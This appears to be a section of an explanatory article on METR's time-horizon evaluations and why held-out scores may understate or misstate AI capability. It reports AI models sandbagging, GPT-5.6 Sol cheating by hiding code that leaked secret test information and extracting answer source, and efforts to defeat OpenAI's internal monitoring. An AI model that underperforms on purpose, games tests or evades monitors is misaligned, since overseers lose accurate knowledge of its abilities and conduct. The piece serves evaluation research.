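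METR didn't mention development tasks either when it announced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It updated 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST, and the paper's dev set contained no HCAST tasks, so the new ones were probably held out too, unless METR had since started using them for development.

The new suite shows that a held-out score also depends on which tasks are held out. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and random noise. It assigns a smaller share to its new software platform. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old platform and 270 on the new one. (In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its horizon estimates.)

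METR's page of current time horizons states the split explicitly. It describes lighter tuning than METR's 2024 guidelines do, and mentions neither a good-faith attempt to fix real failures nor a rule for when to stop. After tuning, the evaluators launch about 1,000 test runs, look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens. They may also have to repair broken tasks and restart runs. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, while the 2024 protocol allowed about a month.

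If METR's usual scaffolds worked poorly with new models, its scores would be too low even with a perfect split. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR's scaffold comparison described earlier, found no sign of this problem for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. This result matched METR's earlier tests on a few other models. If Claude Code or Codex had done better and METR had reported the higher horizon, it would have used the scored tasks to choose a scaffold.

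## What a held-out score leaves unknown about full capability

The split keeps tuning from inflating the score, but the score can still understate the model's full capability. If evaluators stop tuning too early, or never think of a better scaffold, the agent will fail tasks that the model could have done, and the results may look the same as if the model had reached its limit.

### The lower-bound argument

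A success is much stronger evidence about what a model can do than a failure is. If an agent repairs a broken web server, the model can evidently do this task with that scaffold. If the agent fails, a different prompt, tool or round of fine-tuning might still have worked, and nobody can try every combination. As METR wrote in its report on DeepSeek-R1, "there's no way to prove an elicitation technique can't be improved upon further".

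Adding test tasks gives a more precise estimate of an agent's success rate, but doesn't show how much better the model could do with a different scaffold. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 40%, and a scaffold that nobody has tried would raise the same model to 60%. With 77 test tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 7,700 tasks, it is about 1.1 points, but the agent's success rate is still 20 points below what the model can achieve. This shortfall is the elicitation gap, and ordinary confidence intervals don't include it. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that uncertainty came from resampling the tasks, and the interval doesn't account for scaffolds that METR never tried.

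*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares scaffolds on one benchmark, notes that for this reason Kwa and colleagues treat their time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

A score may be unreliable even as a lower bound, because luck, cheating or faulty tasks can inflate it, and it may not hold in another scaffold. *DCAS* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that every fine-tuned model tested got worse in at least one scaffold other than the one it was trained in.

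METR also treats its scores as rough upper bounds on real-world performance. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explains that agents rarely do as well in real-world settings as on benchmarks. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A score can therefore overstate how an agent would do in messier work, even if a better scaffold might raise the score on the test tasks. But it may not overstate performance on a real project if someone puts a lot of effort into a scaffold for that project. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a C compiler that Claude agents built and that could compile the Linux kernel, which took weeks of agent time and substantial scaffolding.

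### Transfer to AI research tasks

Gains from tuning on one kind of task may also not transfer to another. METR had no held-out dev set for RE-Bench, and it had found that its general dev set didn't generalise well to AI research. It therefore did less elicitation for R1 on RE-Bench than on its general tasks.

METR still had to choose a scaffold, and it picked AIDE over Triframe because AIDE did better on initial runs. Without a dev set, those runs presumably used the scored tasks. Choosing between two scaffolds this way would bias the score slightly upward, while light elicitation would bias it downward. We can't tell which effect was larger. METR also paired R1 with a faster model that gave feedback, similar to an arrangement that had done very well on MLE-Bench, another benchmark of machine learning work. Borrowing settings from a different benchmark is a sensible substitute for a dev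 set, because nobody has fitted them to the scored tasks.

Given 16 hours per task, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. o1 did roughly as well in one hour, although the two models had similar time horizons on METR's general tasks. R1 may have been much worse than o1 at AI research, or METR may have brought out less of its ability on these tasks.

A separate dev set for each important domain would help, but a single task can occupy an expert for a full working day, and some work is hard to turn into automatically scored tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included more open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When models designed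 new AI evaluations, METR's employees considered none of them useful. Even a well-elicited coding score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can do work that requires judgment.

### Time, access and token budgets

METR couldn't put an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities, partly because the agent had improved substantially after a small amount of work on the scaffold and many of its remaining failures still looked fixable. When a few days of tuning produce large gains, a few more days may well do the same. If the dev score is still rising with every day of work when the evaluators stop, they have stopped too early. A flat dev score is less informative, since they may have run out of ideas.

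METR later tested an early version of the full o1. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical paper on such evaluations, notes that METR had far fewer resources for this than its example protocol recommended. METR expected its results to be underestimates because it had little time to improve the scaffolds and gave the agents limited computing time.

The schedule for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also tight. METR received an early version on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7, which turned out to be the final one. On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected this version and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, so it had almost no time for another round of tuning.

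Evaluators can check whether a token budget is too small more easily than whether a better scaffold would raise the score, because they can't test scaffolds that don't exist yet. METR limited R1 to 8 million tokens per run and thought a higher limit might help, since R1 wasted many tokens on long, repetitive reasoning. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens and calculated what its time horizon would have been at smaller budgets. Additional tokens helped only modestly beyond 5 million, so the limit probably didn't hold the model back much.

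More help from the developer can also narrow the gap between a held-out score and full capability. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a guide to setting up Codex, access to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer restrictions. An evaluator with such access may be able to elicit more capability from a model than ordinary users can, which makes a low score more convincing evidence of limited capability.

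### Reusing the test set

METR measures successive models on largely the same test tasks. Its log lists eight models between February and May 2026, after it introduced the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Staff get to know these tasks while checking runs for cheating and making repairs, and they also learn which scaffolds did well. This knowledge may influence how they choose or design a scaffold for the next model, so information about the test set can leak into the tuning even if they try the scaffold only on dev tasks. This is an inference from how METR works, not a measured effect.

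The earlier example with ten equally good scaffolds shows how large this error could be. Choosing the best scorer on the test tasks overstated its success rate by 8.6 points. Suppose half the variance in those scores came from luck in individual runs, and half from how well each scaffold suited the tasks. If the evaluators reuse the winning scaffold for a new model, it may keep its advantage from fit but not from luck. The new model's score would then be about 4.3 points too high, even though nobody had tuned the agent on the new model's test results.

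In practice, the effect may be smaller, because most of the scaffold changes METR describes are general and because METR also adds new tasks. METR reported that Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and a scaffold built before the new tasks existed can't have been fitted to them. METR could test for a leak by running an old scaffold on old and new tasks that take people the same amount of time. A lower success rate on the new tasks would suggest a leak, though the new tasks might also just be harder for models.

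### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on an evaluation. A sandbagging model would probably hold back on both development and held-out tasks, so the two scores could agree closely and both be far too low. Checking for a gap between them wouldn't reveal the problem. METR said that its evaluation of R1 wasn't robust to intentional sandbagging, and that it hadn't tried to verify that R1 couldn't misrepresent its capabilities.

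METR suggests checking for this problem with a password-locked model. The evaluators run the whole procedure, including elicitation, without giving the model its password. If the procedure works as METR intends, the lock shouldn't affect the final score.

In an invented example, a model scores 60% on the test set with the password and 20% without it. Evaluators tune the password-locked model on the dev tasks, and its test score without the password rises to 58%, so they have recovered nearly all of the hidden ability. Because the test tasks were held out, they also know that the tuning didn't merely teach the model to do the dev tasks. If the score had risen to only 35%, the same procedure could badly underestimate a real model that hid its abilities in a similar way.

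Passing this test would be encouraging, but a lock that researchers train into a model may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own. An outside evaluator who can't fine-tune the model also has fewer ways to remove either one. METR doesn't consider the test a hard requirement.

METR looked for signs of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning, using 81 transcripts from two versions of the model. METR used GPT-5 to check 51 of them. It flagged seven, and human reviewers found that all seven were false alarms. METR read the other 30 by hand and found no sandbagging either. In an earlier test, the GPT-5 monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples.

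These numbers don't rule out occasional sandbagging. Only 31 of the transcripts came from RE-Bench, and most of the others came from scenarios about misbehaviour, where a model has less reason to hide its technical skills. If the monitor catches 79% of real cases too, and the runs are independent, finding none in 31 transcripts is compatible at the 95% level with sandbagging in up to about 12% of such runs. The real uncertainty is larger, because a model that wanted to hide its abilities might not write down its intention. METR thought the model could recognise relatively easily that it was taking a METR test.

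### Cheating and tasks that are too easy

The split also fails to help when a model cheats on the test tasks. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had evaluated in its ReAct scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

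| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR didn't consider any of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success instead of failure made that model's horizon more than 23 times as long, compared with about 1.4 times as long for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Discarding the cheating runs wasn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

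Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable way to measure what a model achieved within the rules. But it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. METR believes the prompt and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. Evaluators could therefore try to reduce cheating on the dev set, but they would still have to inspect the test runs.

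The tasks have also become too easy. To locate a model's 50% horizon, evaluators need some tasks that it usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which made it hard to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above that limit. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help evaluators measure longer horizons but won't make cheating any easier to score.

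### Safety margins and evidence from developers

If evaluators can't close the elicitation gap, they can allow for it with a safety margin. METR calculated such a margin in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though mainly to allow for further development of OpenAI's models. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting horizons. It moved the starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before the release, and projected the trend forward. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

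Better elicitation alone could take up the entire factor-of-five margin. On the curve from the previous section (β ≈ 0.82), that factor corresponds to raising the success rate from 50% to about 79% on tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes. If an untried scaffold had that effect, no margin would remain for better models. The projection also starts from the same scores that may be too low. If METR had underestimated every model's horizon by half, the projected limit would be half as high as it should be.

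By METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026, two months after the date of the projection. This is below 13 hours 25 minutes, but it only weakly supports the margin because the task suite had changed and the confidence interval extends to 40 hours.

Developers know things about their models that outside tuning can't reveal. OpenAI assured METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. These assurances cover some of the most serious ways a held-out score could mislead. But METR didn't verify them, and OpenAI had an interest in a favourable assessment. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions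 in response, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Evidence of this sort mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based mainly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had detected the model's overt misbehaviour, because it would probably detect worse tendencies too. But METR acknowledges that a future model that misbehaves much less might be either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell which, and a traditional evaluation before release doesn't provide that.

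In a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that pre-deployment testing isn't an adequate framework for managing AI risk. A developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and someone could steal it during that time. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore asks for evidence about incidents inside the company, how much AI is speeding up its research, and whether its agents could get away with serious harm. In a pilot described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

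Monitoring makes a safety case less dependent on finding the best possible scaffold. If a company can reliably catch harmful actions by its agents, it matters less that a test underestimated their capabilities by a factor of two. But monitoring also needs testing. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.
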